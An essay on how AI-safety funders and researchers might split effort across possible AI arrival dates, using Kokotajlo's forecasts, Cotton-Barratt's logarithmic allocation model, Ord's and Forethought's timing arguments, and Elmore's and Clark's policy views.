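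Ord's examples of slow projects are encouraging, but he chose ones that succeeded. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. Many other new organisations and fields failed, so a founder should allow for ordinary failure as well as for the chance that AI arrives before the project has had time to work.

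### An example by presidential term

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28 percent chance that AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later. Suppose a foundation has 100 units of money to divide among projects aimed at these four periods.

The best projects usually get money first, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. If every unit did equal good, the foundation should spend everything on the next term, which has the highest probability. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 units to 20 then helps about as much as going from 20 to 40.

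Let *p* be the probability that AI arrives in a period, *w* the relative effect of a given amount of effort aimed at that period, and *x* the amount spent on it. Under the logarithmic rule, one more unit adds a benefit proportional to *pw*/*x*. The best split makes this added benefit equal for all four periods, since otherwise the foundation could gain by moving a unit from one period to another. Each period should therefore get a share proportional to *pw*.

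If effort aimed at the current term is worth twice as much as effort aimed at any other period, the four products are 56, 35, 13 and 24, which add up to 128. The current term then gets 56/128, or 44 percent, of the effort.

| Assumption | Current term, to January 2029 | Next term, 2029–2033 | Following term, 2033–2037 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is worth the same in every period | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
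| Early effort is worth twice as much | 44% | 27% | 10% | 19% |
| Early effort is worth half as much | 16% | 41% | 15% | 28% |
| Worth the same, but a 50 percent chance of arrival by January 2029 | 50% | 24% | 9% | 17% |

Even when early effort is worth twice as much, more than half the money goes to later dates. When early effort is worth half as much, about a sixth of the money still goes to the current term.

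The last row uses a probability close to Kokotajlo's November 2026 forecast for a similar milestone and reduces the other three probabilities proportionally. Doubling the value of early effort raises the current term's share slightly less than this new forecast does. Forecasts can move this much within a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A foundation should therefore expect to redo the calculation and avoid promising all its money at once.

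The group's forecasts now also assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A foundation that expects governments to slow development should give later dates more weight than those forecasts do.

The shares in the table are for everyone's combined effort, so a single donor should look at what others already fund. Suppose other donors have spent 60 units on the current term, 20 on the next, 10 on the following one and 10 on later dates. Even if early effort is worth twice as much, a new donor with 10 units should give about 4 to the next term, 6 to the latest dates and nothing to the current term. Ord suspects AI safety is in this situation, though he admits that it is hard to know how people currently divide their work.

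One person can't usefully do 44 percent of an emergency plan and 19 percent of a PhD, so Ord recommends that people specialise. Someone who advises a minister today should probably keep doing that, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it.

### Whether to work only on early arrival

Some researchers would put nearly all effort into the next few years. They argue that only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives in 2028, whereas later periods will have more people and money. Early work also tends to stay useful if AI comes late. The table doesn't include this advantage, so it somewhat understates the case for early work.

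Cotton-Barratt tested the argument about people and money with estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. The median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that people could aim work at an early arrival 1.5 times as well, and that the later problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra unit of early-focused work was then worth

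0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

times as much as a unit of later-focused work.

That model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work people do in future. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that effort on each problem grows exponentially and that any boost today persists. In that model, later-focused work is worth about 1.5 times as much as early-focused work. The individual estimates also varied widely. One researcher thought the later problem would receive only 1.4 times as much work, which would reduce the 3.3 to about 0.5.

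The first figure would probably be more favourable to early work today. Cotton-Barratt counted arrivals up to 2035 as "soon". Under forecasts like Ord's, whose median is 2038, an arrival by 2035 is far more than 0.22 times as likely as a later one. But there is a gap in the argument from the second model, since later periods will have more people only if somebody recruits and trains them.

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) suggested that one early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, from which many AI safety researchers come, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates it would be 1.2 to 1.6 times its present size in two years, and 2.4 to 7.5 times in nine. Recruiting can therefore do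 little to prepare for an arrival in 2028 but a great deal for one in 2035.

Preparing for early arrival dates now and leaving the rest until later doesn't solve this problem, because a programme that needs ten years to be ready for 2036 has to start in 2026.

Ord's 2014 essay also makes a good argument for waiting, which is that people are nearsighted about distant problems. Ord warned that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it could so easily address the wrong danger. He recommended spending a decade recruiting and setting priorities, then doing more direct research. That decade has passed, and researchers can now study capable systems directly, so the same reasoning supports much more direct research.

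The Forethought note suggests different planning dates for different people. Researchers and officials who can start at once probably have the most influence over an early arrival, when skilled people are scarcer than money. Donors may achieve more by planning for around 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. People trying to improve the world after AI arrives, assuming humans keep control of it, should perhaps plan for 2045.

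The note's argument relies partly on two sets of estimates of how valuable the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. That future is 1.29 times as valuable in one set, and 1.54 times in the other, if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. Leaving aside how likely each date is, a researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 or 1.5 points, depending on the set.

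Those ratios are much less precise than their decimal places imply. For 2027, one set of estimates puts the chance that people with good enough values will have power at 57 percent, and the other puts it at 16 percent. The note also warns that the same exercise on a different day could easily have ranked 2027 first. Its distinction between researchers and donors is more useful, because it depends on how quickly each group can use its resources.

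### The cost of acting as if time is short

An organisation that expects AI within two years may ask its staff to work at a pace they can't sustain, spend its reserves and ask for every favour it is owed. If AI takes longer to arrive, the organisation has less energy, money and goodwill for the later years.

Suppose a team does 30 percent more work than usual for the two years left in the current presidential term, but exhaustion and resignations then reduce its output to 15 percent below normal. Its total output stays ahead of a steady team's until about January 2033. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 probabilities, there is a 63 percent chance that AI arrives before then. If output fell to 30 percent below normal instead, the lead would last only until about January 2031, and the chance of AI arriving by then would be a little under half.

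Whether a sprint is a good bet therefore depends on how well the team recovers and how much more valuable early work is than later work, and nobody has good figures for either. Some urgent jobs, such as responding to a break-in by AI agents, justify a sprint whatever the forecast. The risk is clearer with money, since a foundation that spent everything by January 2029 would have a 72 percent chance of having nothing left when AI arrived.

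Goodwill may be the hardest to replace, since people who made sacrifices for an early date may refuse to make more once that date passes. Ord also worries about groups that compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now. If AI arrives in 2035, different politicians and companies may be in charge, and those groups will have compromised for nothing.

### Elmore's case against watching the forecasts

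Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that people spend far too much time on forecasts. She argues that the danger has been clear enough to act on for years, and that a policy that needs revising after every small change in the expected date is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She proposes an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, until it is safe to continue. That policy doesn't depend on whether AI would otherwise arrive in three years or ten.

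This is convincing for measures with small downsides. If protecting models from theft is worthwhile at any hazard rate above 0.1 percent a year, someone who estimates the rate at 1 percent and someone who estimates it at 10 percent should both support it. It is less convincing for a pause, which would delay medical and economic benefits every year it lasted. A 5 percent total risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent a year if spread evenly over five years, but about 0.1 percent a year if spread over fifty. The higher rate might justify an immediate pause when the lower rate would not.

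Campaigning for a pause requires much less sacrifice than pausing, however, and a treaty could take years to negotiate. Someone who thinks a pause will not be necessary until 2035 may still have good reason to campaign now. Critics worry that early campaigns use up influence that people will need at the decisive moment. Elmore expects campaigns to build influence instead, because people are more likely to demand a pause after a frightening incident if they already know the idea. The support that a slowdown had in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, fits this view, but the incident might have produced the same support without any earlier campaign.

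Elmore is also right that a project can do good before it is finished. She describes people who abandon work that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster that often turns out to be worse. If a five-year campaign would have done 30 percent of its good by the time an early AI arrived, its expected value in Ord's example would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86, compared with 80 for the book.

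Forecasts still matter for some choices. Whether AI is likely to arrive in 2, 5 or 20 years should affect whether a student begins a PhD, but moving the median forecast from 2031 to 2032 should rarely change anyone's plans.

### Actions for every date and for one period

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that he had until then advocated policies that are useful whether AI comes early or late (*What if the timelines are correct?*, Clark 2025). These include outside testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of AI's economic effects, stronger security at leading developers, and investment in chip factories and electricity. The investment could help a country at any date, but it is a doubtful precaution because it might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

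Other actions depend heavily on the date.

| Action | Most useful if AI comes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and protection against theft | Early or late | Today's models already need both |
| Detailed safety plans using existing techniques | Early | Later systems may work differently |
| Building influence inside today's leading companies | Early | Rivals or governments may take the lead |
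| Teaching school students about AI safety | Late | They need years to reach useful jobs |
| Supporting candidates for state office | Late | They need time to rise to national office |
| Building an AI safety field in China | Late | It takes years, and China is more likely to lead by then |
| Creating a European or international AI project | Late | It could not catch up in two years |

Ord told Wiblin that starting a European project would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. A donor who funded only actions that work at every arrival date would never pay for that project, or for most of the other actions in the table.

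Clark doubted that measures that help whenever powerful AI arrives would be enough if it arrived by the end of 2027, and considered riskier steps for that case, such as staging dramatic demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. These might persuade politicians in time, but if the misuse didn't follow, the audience could take the next warning less seriously. Training researchers on today's models is a safer way to prepare for an early arrival, because they can move on to other problems if powerful AI takes longer.
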